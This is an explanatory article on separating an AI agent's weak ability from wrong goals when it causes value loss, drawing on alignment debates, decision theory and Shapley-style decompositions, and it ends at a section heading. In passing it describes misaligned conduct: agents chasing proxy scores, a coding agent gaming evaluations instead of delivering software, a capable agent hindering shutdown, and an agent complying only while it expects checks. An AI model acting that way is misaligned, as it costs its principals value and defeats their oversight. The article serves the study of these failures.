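# Separating weak ability from wrong goals when an AI agent fails its principal

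## What value loss is and why its cause matters

An AI agent acts on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. It may place orders, write and run code, book travel or move money, often without anyone approving each step. When the agent leaves the principal worse off than it could have, it may have planned badly, relied on false beliefs about the world, or pursued something the principal did not want. Economists, lawyers and political scientists call the human version the principal-agent problem, in which someone delegates authority to an agent whose actions do not always serve her interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes how AI researchers have taken up the parallel. With a learned system, the principal also cannot look up the agent's objective in a document, because developers train the system rather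 than write its rules.

When a café owner hands the weekly milk order to an AI agent, the owner is the principal. The agent's *policy* is the rule, explicit or learned, that maps what it observes (stock in the fridge, last week's sales, the weather forecast) to a number of litres. The policy can be interpreted as the product of an *objective*, the ranking of outcomes that the agent's choices appear to serve, and a *world model*, the agent's beliefs about the state of the world and what its actions would cause. The *planner* is whatever turns the objective and the world model into a policy, including any limits and biases, such as a habit of rounding up to full crates.

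Say the café uses 100 litres a week, each litre costs $1, and each litre that goes into a drink brings in $5. An order of 100 litres leaves the owner $400. The agent orders 160, sixty litres go down the sink, and the owner keeps $340. The *value loss* is $60 a week. In general

$$L = V(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi)$$

where $V$ is value to the principal, $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi^{*}$ is the best available policy. Decision theorists call a quantity of this kind regret. Since $V$ is the principal's own value, an agent that does superbly by some other measure gets no credit for it. $V$ is also an average over the ways things might turn out, so one unlucky week under a sensible rule is no value loss. And the phrase "best available" hides a decision. If the owner compares the agent with rules that use a festival calendar it has never seen, every missed festival adds to $L$; if she leaves such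 rules out, it doesn't.

The agent may have ordered 160 litres because it has the wrong week for the town festival. Its forecast may be fine, but it may add a safety margin to each day's figure and then another to the total. Or its developer may have rewarded it in training for a low count of complaints about missing milk, so that it now puts keeping the fridge full above the owner's profit. The invoice looks the same in every case. If the festival date or the doubled margin explains the order, the $60 is a *capability shortfall*, the part of a value loss that comes from weak planning, weak execution or false beliefs. If the complaint count explains it, the $60 is *goal divergence*, the part that comes from the agent's objective differing from the principal's. An agent can have the wrong date and the wrong goal at once. Formal proposals divide the $60 by calculating how much would remain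 under a corrected objective or under true beliefs, and there is a proof that the orders alone, however many the owner collects, are not enough to determine the division.

### Trying to help, and managing to

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) proposes a much-cited way to separate weak ability from wrong goals. It defines an AI as aligned with its operator, H, when the AI "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano's model is a human assistant who tries as hard as she can to help. She may misunderstand an instruction, or miss a side effect because she doesn't know enough about the world. She might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. More knowledge would make her a better assistant, but in Christiano's usage it would not make her more aligned.

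For Christiano, an assistant is aligned if it is trying to do what H wants, even if it is mistaken about what that is. If an assistant buys apples because it thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges, Christiano calls this aligned behaviour, because the assistant was trying to please H and only its belief about H was wrong. Suppose the milk agent over-orders because it wrongly thinks the owner can't bear to run out. On Christiano's reading, the $60 loss is a capability shortfall. An observer who describes the agent's objective as "never run out" will count the same $60 as goal divergence.

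In the discussion under the post, Vanessa Kosoy pressed this point with inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. If the method rests on poor assumptions about human behaviour, the system could arrive at an entirely wrong account of what the user wants. Kosoy asked whether such a system is mistaken about the user or optimising something else. Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind, answered that he would not call it aligned, though he granted that the case was fuzzy. He also accepted her wider complaint that the verdict depends on an interpretation of the algorithm and not on the algorithm alone, but he thought such an interpretation could still give a lot of evidence about safety.

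Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system, and he warned against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Evolution, for example, optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans are not trying to maximise it. For very weak systems, it may not even make sense to ask what their motives are.

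Shah's restatement of Christiano's post has been as influential as the post itself. Researchers had mostly split the problem into defining the behaviour they wanted and then optimising for it. Christiano's definition suggested first building a system that is trying to do what people want (motivation), then making it good enough to succeed (competence). Shah preferred this split mainly because it puts the urgent part of the problem in motivation. A system that tries to help will make mistakes, but it seems much less likely to cause human extinction, whereas under the older split a failure in either half can be fatal. He could also imagine a human who sincerely tries to help him, but not one who works out the optimal behaviour for his goals. Finally, a slightly wrong definition can produce very bad outcomes under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking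 its target once someone optimises for it), while Shah hoped that a slightly wrong motivation would do only slight damage. He also listed drawbacks. The split is informal, little work had used it, and many researchers expected any sufficiently intelligent system to behave like a maximiser of some fixed utility function, which would bring the older problems back.

In a 2019 talk posted as *AI Alignment Landscape*, Christiano used the name "intent alignment" for his narrow notion and placed it beside competence and coping with the effects of AI. According to a newsletter comment beneath the talk, reliable ability matters less if a system is well motivated, because the system will "hopefully" check with people before it does anything unusual and irreversible. The argument depends heavily on that check, but recognising an irreversible action takes knowledge and judgement, so the system's safety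 still requires some competence.

### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, who argued with both men at length under the 2018 post, thought the motivation-competence split was potentially very useful but denied that it separates urgent problems from the rest. He considered two competence problems urgent: helping people better understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. A well-meaning AI might also do damage on its own by giving people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offering them pleasures more addictive than social media, or, while sincerely trying to help, producing moral arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive.

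Christiano conceded that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower research priorities, and that he should not have written that the problems outside his definition were less urgent. He still wanted a separate name for a separate problem, and he defended his own priorities with rough estimates. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years at more than one in three, and thought misalignment in those scenarios would destroy perhaps 20% of the value of the future. Together these give an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. He thought work on how society's values change was maybe ten times less cost-effective. Shah replied that a well-motivated system would easily see that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible high-impact actions until they did. He was less hopeful about manipulation, because defending against it probably takes great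 competence.

Dai's answer to Shah is the strongest argument in the exchange. He agreed that it is easy to see that one should help, but said that helping is much harder. "High-impact" also has no meaning without some idea of what matters. An agent that is very unsure of its principal's values could regard almost any action, including carrying on as before, as irreversible and momentous, so good motives alone are not enough for it to know when to stop and ask.

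His other objection was that solutions to the two halves don't combine. An aligned utility function, if someone had one, could be used in stronger and stronger maximisers. A perfect imitation of a well-meaning human would solve the motivation problem, but there is no evident way to make it more competent. Suppose developers try by giving the imitation a superintelligent oracle to consult, and the imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question. If the oracle's optimisation in answering it ends the world, it is unclear whether the failure was one of motivation or competence.

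Shah called this a failure of competence, since the imitation neither wanted it nor foresaw it. Dai replied that once the oracle turned harmful, the system as a whole was no longer trying to do what its operator wanted. Shah then said he would not apply the distinction between competence and goals to a system of several agents, and Dai pointed out that Christiano's research programme relied on such systems. Christiano disagreed with Shah, writing that "trying" applies to many agents as well as to one. In his view, the oracle is not aligned when it faces questions of that kind, and the combined system is not aligned in situations where the human would ask them. If the parts have different goals, the whole may be trying to do several things at once, and it is aligned only if the operator wants all of them. Shah withdrew his general claim about multi-agent systems.

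The drawback of this repair, as Dai pointed out, is that alignment becomes a property of a system in a situation. The label also comes to depend on where one draws the boundary of the agent. The disaster is a capability shortfall if the agent is the imitation alone, but goal divergence if the agent is the imitation plus the oracle. Anyone dividing a value loss between capability shortfall and goal divergence therefore has to say first which system is the agent, and for a team of agents that consult one another there may be several defensible answers.

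### Ability and goal under new conditions

An agent's goals and abilities can both work well in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) examines this problem in mesa-optimisers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach some objective. Training selects a mesa-optimiser for doing well on the developer's objective, so it should do so competently in situations similar to training. In a new situation, it may stop working competently, or it may competently pursue an objective that matched the developer's in training but no longer does. Engineers usually measure robustness on one scale, as the drop in performance between old and new conditions. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", because a low score on the single scale does not show which of the two failed.

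Suppose the café changes supplier. An agent whose skills don't carry over submits blank orders to the new website until someone notices. An agent whose skills carry over, and which cares about full fridges, finds that the new supplier sells on credit and fills the cold store. Mikulik judged competent pursuit of a wrong objective to be generally the more dangerous failure. Errors caused by confusion don't push towards any particular outcome, and they tend to be easy to notice. An agent that skilfully pursues a wrong goal keeps working towards outcomes the principal doesn't want, and a sufficiently capable one might, in his example, hinder attempts to shut it down. He concluded that, for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competence with the wrong aim.

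The argument holds for two agents in the same position, and it concerns the worst outcomes more than the average ones. When the agents' positions differ, a blunder can be worse than a wrong goal. A confused agent in charge of a power grid can do far more harm than a milk agent with odd priorities. How often training produces a badly wrong goal is a separate question, and researchers disagree about it. Shah told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that it happens by default.

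Mikulik conceded that his two axes, unlike the single scale, had no obvious grounding in measurable quantities. This is a problem because the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for a failure of ability that could not equally be described as a failure of objective. Another offered robots that plan by search and do badly in new settings because the search is too hard, but admitted that anyone who inferred such a robot's goal from its behaviour, assuming it planned perfectly, would arrive at a different goal from the one its designers put in. The case made in the thread for keeping two dimensions was that people usually have more evidence than behaviour alone, since they can fine-tune a model or change its prompt and see what happens. The distinction also matters in practice, according to the thread, because failures of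 ability may well fade as systems grow while failures of alignment may get worse.

### What turns on the cause

How the café owner should fix the problem depends on its cause. If the agent had the wrong festival date, it needs a better calendar, and if it doubled the margin, it needs a better planner. Neither fix would help if the agent values a full fridge, and a more accurate forecast would only help it keep the fridge full more reliably.

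Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plans on the same distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A system makes a *mistake* when it causes harm without realising it. For example, an agent running a power grid might cause an outage by overloading a transmission line that it doesn't know needs maintenance. In *misalignment*, the system knows that the harm it causes goes against what the developer intended. They recommend addressing mistakes by making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, automatically checking the safety of each action, and deploying in stages. They plan to address misalignment with better oversight and training, backed by a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider and uses monitoring and limits on access. They think severe harm is significantly less likely from mistakes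 than from misalignment, because ordinary safety engineering works well where there is no adversary, but they add that "severe" is a very high bar.

Shah and colleagues separate misalignment from incompetence slightly differently than Christiano does. They use "know" very broadly, so a model counts as misaligned even if training has taught it to believe honestly that the developer is wrong and some harmful action is good. Christiano's definition allows some honest errors of this kind to count as failures of competence. Shah and colleagues also warn that their categories overlap and leave gaps, and that real cases will often be mixtures.

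The cause of a value loss also affects what to expect from the agent's next version. Better planning and more accurate beliefs should reduce a loss caused by weak ability, but they don't help when the agent already knows what it is doing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model of such an agent. The agent divides its computing capacity between useful services and an unauthorised task, and it values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score that only the unauthorised task earns. It correctly foresees how the firm's owner will respond. The paper's example is a coding agent that spends effort on passing performance evaluations without delivering the software. Better information would not recover any of that effort, because the agent in the model already has all the information it needs. However, a loss that grows with ability does not prove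 that the agent has a wrong goal, because owners give more capable agents bigger jobs, and an honest mistake in a bigger job loses more value.

It is harder to tell from the cause who is responsible. Shah and colleagues sort risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, but they do this to choose countermeasures, not to assign blame. They have a separate category for harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems, where changing any one party's behaviour would not have prevented the harm. In simpler cases, the cause at least helps identify who may be responsible. If the agent had the wrong festival date, the owner may have failed to enter the right one. If it learned to minimise complaints, the developer chose the reward that taught it to do so. An owner who gave the agent a task it had never done before also bears some responsibility for the result.

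### The case for looking only at the total

A principal might reply that the cause of the loss doesn't matter to her. She has lost $60 either way. She can measure that total, but there is no agreed way to measure how much of it came from weak ability and how much from wrong goals. She has to decide whether to use the agent, and for that she needs to know only whether she does better with it than without it.

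Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give the best argument for this view in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. People often delegate to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own, because the agents' competence makes up for the difference. Financial advisers charge fees their clients would rather not pay, and doctors give a case less thought than the patient would like. In the paper's basic test, the principal estimates how much value she would lose through the agent's wrong decisions, averaged over the problems likely to come up. She delegates if that loss is no greater than the loss from her own wrong decisions, whatever the reasons for the errors.

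In one example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice must decide whether to open a box that holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. The average is −$12.50, so on her own she leaves it shut and gets nothing. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the four amounts. But Bob weighs money by its square root, so he treats losing $400 as only four times as bad as losing $25, and he sometimes opens the box when Alice, knowing what he knows, would not. Letting him choose still brings her about $23 on average. She would get about $29 if he valued money as she does, so his different objective costs her about $6, but she should still delegate to him. Herrmann and colleagues recommend delegating even when Alice must pay a $50 fee, because their score counts correct refusals as gains. In plain dollars, she would do better to leave the box shut if the fee were above about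 $23. They also consider the extreme case of an agent that tries to minimise the principal's payoff. The principal still gains by delegating if the agent's greater reach gives it only options that are better for her than her own best one.

This seems right as advice on whether to use a given agent for a given kind of task, but it may no longer hold when the task changes. If the −$400 in the box becomes −$600, the same Bob, still looking into another box, brings Alice only about $6, while the like-minded Bob still brings her $29. Alice could not have foreseen this from the earlier total, but she could have if she had known what Bob values. Herrmann and colleagues prove a related general result, that a principal is right to delegate every problem in a sufficiently rich range only if learning what the agent believes and values would lead her to share its preferences among actions. However accurate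 the agent is, it must therefore be almost perfectly aligned with her before she can trust it with every problem.

To estimate the total before deployment, Alice needs some idea of what Bob believes and wants, the two things she hoped to ignore. She could instead try him out and see how much money she makes. Herrmann and colleagues sketch a version of their framework in which the principal learns whether to delegate this way, over many rounds, but they add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. A café can tolerate a few weeks of spoiled milk while it finds out what its agent is like, but the operator of a power grid can't run the same kind of trial.

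## Splitting the loss by correcting the objective or the beliefs

One way to divide a value loss is to ask what the agent would have done with one of its faults repaired. If we replaced its objective with the principal's (the *corrected objective*) and left its beliefs and planning alone, the principal's gain would measure the goal divergence. If we instead kept the agent's own objective and gave it a perfectly accurate world model (the *oracle world model*), her gain would measure how much she lost because of the agent's false beliefs.

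Write $P(u,m)$ for the policy that a planner $P$ produces from an objective $u$ and a world model $m$, and let $u^{*}$ and $m^{*}$ stand for the corrected objective and the oracle world model. $V$ is still value to the principal in the real world, whatever the agent wants or believes. Correcting the objective first and the beliefs next gives

$$\begin{aligned} L ={}& \big[V(P(u^{*},m)) - V(P(u,m))\big] && \text{(goal term)}\\ &+ \big[V(P(u^{*},m^{*})) - V(P(u^{*},m))\big] && \text{(belief term)}\\ &+ \big[V(\pi^{*}) - V(P(u^{*},m^{*}))\big] && \text{(planner term)} \end{aligned}$$

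The sum telescopes because each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms add up to $L$ for any agent. The equation would hold even if the terms were poor measures of what they are named after. The capability shortfall is the sum of the belief and planner terms.

This three-way split combines standard definitions and is not an established theorem. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to it. It treats the planner as a fixed procedure that takes a description of the world and returns a policy. Running the planner on the agent's learned model gives the policy the agent actually follows, and running it on the true world gives a counterfactual policy. The agent's part of the loss is how far the counterfactual policy falls short of the best available one, and the world model's part is the difference between the counterfactual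 and actual policies. The learned model includes rewards as well as the effects of actions, so a wrong reward counts towards the world model's part and there is no separate goal term.

Zhu and colleagues also require the planner, the available actions, the computing budget and the source of randomness to stay the same during the swap. An oracle that also let the agent search for longer or observe more would be a different intervention. If the oracle included next week's actual sales, the café's agent could beat every policy open to it in practice, and the planner term would be negative. An oracle that supplies the true probabilities but not the future outcomes avoids this problem.

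### A purchasing agent

An agent has to buy from one of four suppliers, A, B, C and D, which are worth $100, $70, $40 and $0 to its principal. It seeks high scores in the staff satisfaction survey. It also has two false beliefs. An old price list makes it think A is worth only $60, and it doesn't know that D inflates its scores by sending gift cards to employees who fill in the survey.

| Supplier | True worth | Worth according to the agent | True survey score | Score the agent expects |
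|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Without corrections, the agent expects the best score from C and buys there. The principal gets 40 instead of the possible 100, so the loss is 60. With only the objective corrected, the agent would choose by worth but pick B (70) because of the old price list. With its own objective and the oracle world model, it would know about the gift cards and pick D (0). With both corrections, it would pick A (100). The planner term is zero because the agent always finds the top option given its objective and beliefs. How the loss of 60 divides between the objective and the beliefs depends on which is corrected first.

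| Order of correction | Goal term | Belief term |
|---|---|---|
| Objective, then beliefs | 30 | 30 |
| Beliefs, then objective | 100 | −40 |
| Average | 65 | −5 |

The −40 means that the agent's ignorance was protecting the principal. D was the best way to get high scores, and the agent stayed with C only because it didn't know about the gift cards. If a developer corrected the false beliefs with better data but left the objective unchanged, the principal would be another 40 worse off. The same data would leave her 30 better off if someone had corrected the objective first.

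The two orders differ by 70 in each column because the faults interact. Correcting only the objective gains 30 and correcting only the beliefs loses 40, so the separate effects add up to −10. Correcting both gains 60, which is 70 more. Averaging the two orders gives half of this 70 to each term. This average is the *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory that divides a joint payoff by giving each player the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join.

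The belief term of −5 combines a belief that hurts the principal with one that helps her, so its small size doesn't mean that the beliefs hardly matter. When the old price list and the ignorance about D are separate factors, the Shapley values are 65 for the goal, 15 for the price list and −20 for the ignorance. The goal's share happens to stay at 65 here, but splitting one factor in two can change the shares of the others, so even the averaged answer depends on how finely the analyst divides the agent into factors.

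### Adding the planner

Suppose the agent also has a planning fault. It compares only the suppliers whose catalogues load quickly, which excludes A, while a corrected planner considers all four. The agent still buys from C, and the loss is still 60. The objective, beliefs and planner can now each be the agent's own or corrected, so there are eight counterfactual policies and six orders in which to make the corrections.

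| Order of correction | Goal | Beliefs | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, beliefs, planner | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Goal, planner, beliefs | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Beliefs, goal, planner | 70 | −40 | 30 |
| Beliefs, planner, goal | 100 | −40 | 0 |
| Planner, goal, beliefs | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Planner, beliefs, goal | 100 | −40 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | −10 | 10 |

Repairing the planner helps only when the goal and the beliefs are already right. If either is wrong, someone who repaired only the planner would see no change and might conclude that the planner had been working perfectly.

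This sort of masking occurs in working systems. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, studied an agent that allocates a portfolio in a simulated market, which switches between bull, stagnant and crisis periods. One component guesses the current period, another uses that guess to generate scenarios of future returns, and another picks the portfolio. The guesses were poor, yet giving the generator the true period changed the agent's risk-adjusted return (its Sharpe ratio) by 0.041 ± 0.153 over 16 paired runs, which is indistinguishable from zero. The generator passed on only 29% of the true difference in average returns between bull and crisis periods, so a better guess was unlikely to affect the portfolio much. Alzahrani therefore records a swap that recovers nothing as "unresolved" and does not clear the component.

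In the same simulation, the value of true beliefs depended on what the agent could do with them. Compared with the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios, perfect knowledge of the period added 0.07 ± 0.08 to the Sharpe ratio when the investor could only switch between those two portfolios, and 0.28 ± 0.08 when the investor could hold a different set of weights in each period. Someone who measured only the first figure could easily attribute the small gain to an unpredictable market, when the restriction on actions caused it. The belief term therefore depends on the agent's options as well as its beliefs, and a principal who widens an agent's permissions may change the term without changing the agent's beliefs.

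### The same problem in wage gaps

Economists have used this kind of split since 1973, when Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder separately published methods for decomposing wage gaps. Suppose the men at a firm average 10 years of experience and earn 3,000 dollars for each year, while the women average 8 years and earn 2,000 dollars for each. The gap is 14,000 dollars. At the men's rate, the two extra years account for 6,000 dollars and leave 8,000 unexplained. At the women's rate, they account for 4,000 and leave 10,000 unexplained. Choosing whose rate to use is the same as choosing which factor to change first, and economists call the resulting ambiguity the index number problem.

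In this example, the choice changes only the amounts. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for cases where it reverses the conclusion. They decomposed the difference in death rates between men and women in 139 subsets of data on intensive-care patients, using each sex in turn as the reference. At least one of the two components changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a transformer pretrained for tabular data. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level.

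In one subset, the men's condition on admission appeared to raise their death rate by 2.1 percentage points with women as the reference, but to lower it by 0.7 points with men as the reference, though the decrease was not significantly different from zero. Quintero and colleagues also prove that small samples and badly fitting models are not the only causes of such sign changes. If the regression coefficients are spread evenly over their possible range, the explained component changes sign in half of cases. Real coefficients are not spread like that, and sign changes were rare in US labour-force data.

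They advise analysts to report both directions. They object to Shapley averaging because it merges two questionable numbers and hides that their signs differ. The objection seems right in the purchasing example. A principal who sees "goal 65, beliefs −5" would miss the most useful fact in the table, which is that better information would make this agent worse.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a paper on finding the step where a language-model agent went wrong, describes a failure that occurs only if two steps both go wrong. Correcting either step alone prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the blame adds up to twice the damage. If one step has already been corrected, correcting the other changes nothing, so by that test neither seems to matter. The Shapley value averages over the two orders of correction and gives each step half the blame. Its shares always add up to the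 total effect, which makes it a reasonable way to divide a loss between two causes when nothing favours one order over the other.

The average does not settle which repair to make. No single repair to the purchasing agent changes the principal's income by −5, and a developer deciding what to do next needs to know the effect of the next change with everything else left as it is. Repairs to agents sometimes have a natural order, which wage studies lack. If the next version will have better data and the same objective, the beliefs are corrected first and the relevant figure is −40. When no such plan exists, it is better to report all the counterfactual values (40, 70, 0 and 100) so that readers can work out the effects in either order.

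### Limits on the loss

A different approach measures each kind of error separately and finds the most loss it could cause. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider an agent that receives a utility between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts the future by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so its total discounted utility is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. They define an error of size $\epsilon$ in the agent's utility function, beliefs or optimisation, and prove a limit on the resulting loss. The last column below uses $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, for which the maximum total is 10.

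| Error | What $\epsilon$ limits | Worst-case loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | The gap between the agent's utility and the correct one, in any situation | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
| Belief | The error in the probability of any set of next observations | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Optimisation | The expected value the agent gives up, seen from its starting point | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ at step $t$ | 0.01 at step 1, 10 from step 67 |

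The utility limit has a factor of 2 because an agent can overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one by the same amount. The optimisation limit grows because these agents can rewrite their own policies. A loss at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}$ as much from the start, so an agent with a small initial tolerance for error can turn itself into one that later does very badly. Without self-modification, the loss from poor optimisation stays within $\epsilon$.

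Tětek and colleagues also give a limit on the loss of an agent that discounts the future too steeply. They add the four limits to cover an agent with every kind of error at once, and show that when $\gamma$ is at least one half, some agent loses at least an eighth of that sum.

These guarantees limit the loss that can occur, but they do not divide a loss that has already occurred between wrong goals and false beliefs. The figures 0.2 and 1.65 also don't show that false beliefs are eight times as harmful as wrong goals, because an error of 0.01 in a probability and an error of 0.01 in a utility are different things. When a goal is badly wrong, the limit can be higher than the largest possible loss. If we put the purchasing agent's survey scores and the principal's dollars on a scale from 0 to 1, their valuations of D differ by 1, and the formula allows a loss of up to 2 on a single purchase,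 although the most anyone could lose is 1.

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, prove a similar limit for several principals whose agents interact. They measure alignment by comparing the preferences of a principal and an agent across all possible outcomes, after putting both on a common scale. They measure an agent's individual capability by how much of the utility available to it the agent secures, judged by its own preferences and given what the other agents do. They want any degree of alignment to be possible with any degree of capability, so they do not weight the comparison towards outcomes the agents are likely to reach.

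Unlike the measure of goal difference that Sourbut and colleagues use, the counterfactual goal term depends on the agent's beliefs. The purchasing agent's objective differs from the principal's by a fixed amount on a measure like theirs, but the goal term is 30 under the agent's own beliefs and 100 under true ones. How far an agent's goals are from the principal's is a separate question from how much she has lost because of the difference. Sourbut and colleagues answer the first exactly and give only an upper limit for the second. They also assume that agents know the game they are playing, so their method has no separate term for false beliefs.

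### Mistakes about what the principal wants

Suppose a second purchasing agent wants only to please its principal. It believes she cares about survey scores and shares the first agent's beliefs about the suppliers, so it also buys from C. Its objective needs no correction, so the goal term is zero whichever is corrected first. An oracle world model would include the truth about both her wishes and the suppliers, and with it the agent would pick A. The purchase and the loss of 60 are the same as before, but the averaged goal term is now 0 instead of 65, and the averaged belief term is 60 instead of −5.

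Philosophers would say that this agent wants what the principal wants *de dicto*, because it wants "whatever she wants", but not *de re*, because she doesn't care about the thing it actually pursues. Christiano's definition of alignment uses the *de dicto* reading.

Formal work differs on how to separate wrong goals from wrong beliefs. Tětek and colleagues group the utility function with beliefs and the discount factor under "knowledge", but they measure errors in the utility function separately and call an agent with the wrong utility function misaligned. Zhu and colleagues include rewards in the learned world, so they in effect treat every error about what is valuable as an error about the world. Any of these conventions is workable, but a figure for goal divergence means little unless its author says which convention they used.

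When deciding what to do about the agent, it is more useful to ask how it would respond to new evidence. If the principal says she wants value for money and doesn't care about the survey, the agent that aims to please her switches to B, while the score-seeker stays with C. It seems sensible to count an error about her wishes as a belief error if the agent would revise it after learning more about them, and as a goal error if it wouldn't. The test is imperfect because an agent may revise the error only partly, or only when the correction arrives in a certain form, and a score-seeker might buy from B for as long as it expects someone to check.

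The principal's own false beliefs can also introduce errors into the objective, because many systems learn a reward function from people's choices, which depend on what those people believe. Suppose the principal orders from B because she wrongly thinks that A delivers late. A learning algorithm that has correct information about A's punctuality, and is built to assume she has it too, will infer that she likes B better for its own sake. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that two standard ways of learning from choices have this flaw. They recover a reward function that reproduces the person's choices when combined with the true facts, so her mistakes about the facts become part of the reward, and unlimited data doesn't remove them. Replacing that reward function with the principal's real objective would produce a large goal term, correctly calculated, even though the goal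 divergence began as the principal's false belief.

### Ties and units

Suppose the old price list made A look worth 70, the same as B. With the corrected objective, the purchasing agent would be indifferent between them. If it picked B, the goal term would be 30 and the belief term 30, as before. If it picked A, the goal term would be 60 and the belief term 0. So when the agent considers several policies optimal, the split depends on how it breaks ties. The total loss is unaffected, because policies that tie for best by the principal's own standard, given the facts, are worth the same to her. Ties affect the split only through intermediate policies, which the agent ranks by one standard and the principal judges by another. An analyst can make the tie-breaking rule part of the planner, as Zhu and colleagues do in their proofs, or report the range of possible splits.

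Near-ties are harder to handle. If the price list puts A at 69.99, the agent with the corrected objective picks B, and if it puts A at 70.01, the agent picks A. A difference of two cents in one belief moves 30 dollars from one term to the other. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that, without some assumption about how the planner responds to small changes, a world model can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still cause a large loss or a large gain. The size of a belief term therefore can't be used to judge how wrong the beliefs are.

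Units also matter when the planner is imperfect. A perfect planner needs only a ranking of its options (or of gambles over them), and the ranking is the same in dollars and in cents. But suppose a planner makes random errors, choosing each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/10}$, where $u$ is the option's value. If the accurate values of A and B are 100 and 70 in dollars, it picks A about 95% of the time. If someone enters the same values in tens of dollars, as 10 and 7, it picks A about 57% of the time. Giving such an agent the principal's objective therefore requires deciding how strong her preferences are on the agent's scale, which her ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine.

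Measuring loss by the principal's reward also has a units problem, though a milder one. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) measures an agent's regret by the correctly specified reward, as the value loss does, but also studies "proportional regret" because absolute regret changes when the reward is rescaled. A loss of 60 dollars becomes 6,000 when measured in cents, but each term's fraction of the total stays the same. Fractions are therefore safer for comparing agents, as long as the reader remembers that they can be negative or exceed 100%.

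### Which agents allow the swap

In some agents, the reward function, the model of how the world responds and the search procedure are separate pieces of software. Researchers can then test the counterfactual directly by replacing the reward function or the model, running the search again and measuring how the new policy performs. Zhu and colleagues show that, if the policies are fixed in advance, the error in the estimated terms shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials. They also built 400 pairs of small simulated worlds in which the agent's ordinary record was identical but the cause of its failure differed. They identified the right cause 50.25% of the time from the record alone, which is about chance, and every time when they also had evidence about the action the agent had never tried.

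Developers can do something similar with language-model agents that have separate modules. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) describes a test that replaces four modules, including planning, reasoning and action, with another model's versions in every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five add-ons to a language model with 8 billion parameters. On a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, access to tools contributed 0.177 on average, while a planning module contributed −0.029 (95% interval −0.055 to −0.003), so negative terms occur in real systems as well as invented examples. But the agent's objective and world model come from the underlying language model, not from any of these modules, so such experiments divide up the capability shortfall without isolating the goal divergence.

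The objective of a single trained network can't be directly removed and replaced, because its developers adjusted millions or billions of numbers until the outputs scored well, and no marked subset of those numbers holds the objective. Training the network further on the principal's objective may also alter what it knows and how well it plans, and the swap requires those to stay the same. Prompting it to go by value for money changes its instructions, but an agent that followed instructions only for the sake of survey scores would still have its old objective. Training a fresh network with a better reward gives a clear counterfactual and helps in deciding whether the developer chose a bad reward, but it compares two training runs and two networks that may differ in every respect.

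The deeper difficulty is that $P(u^{*},m)$ has no definite value until someone specifies $P$ and $m$. A network that buys from C might be seeking survey scores, or it might be seeking value for money and falsely believe that C offers the most. Correcting the objective gains the principal 30 under the first reading and nothing under the second. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that observed choices, even combined with a preference for simple explanations, do not determine which reading is right.

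Researchers can still learn much about a network's beliefs. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to use an agent's choices across many goals to infer what it expects each action to lead to. In experiments, the recovered model became more accurate as the agent learned to handle longer tasks, even though the agent still failed completely at some goals. This model could serve as $m$ in the formula, but it does not come with a planner, which researchers would need to compute what the network would have done with a different objective. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) instead estimates a language model's beliefs and values, then calculates how much its chosen action loses by that standard.

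## Why behaviour cannot separate weak planning from a wrong goal

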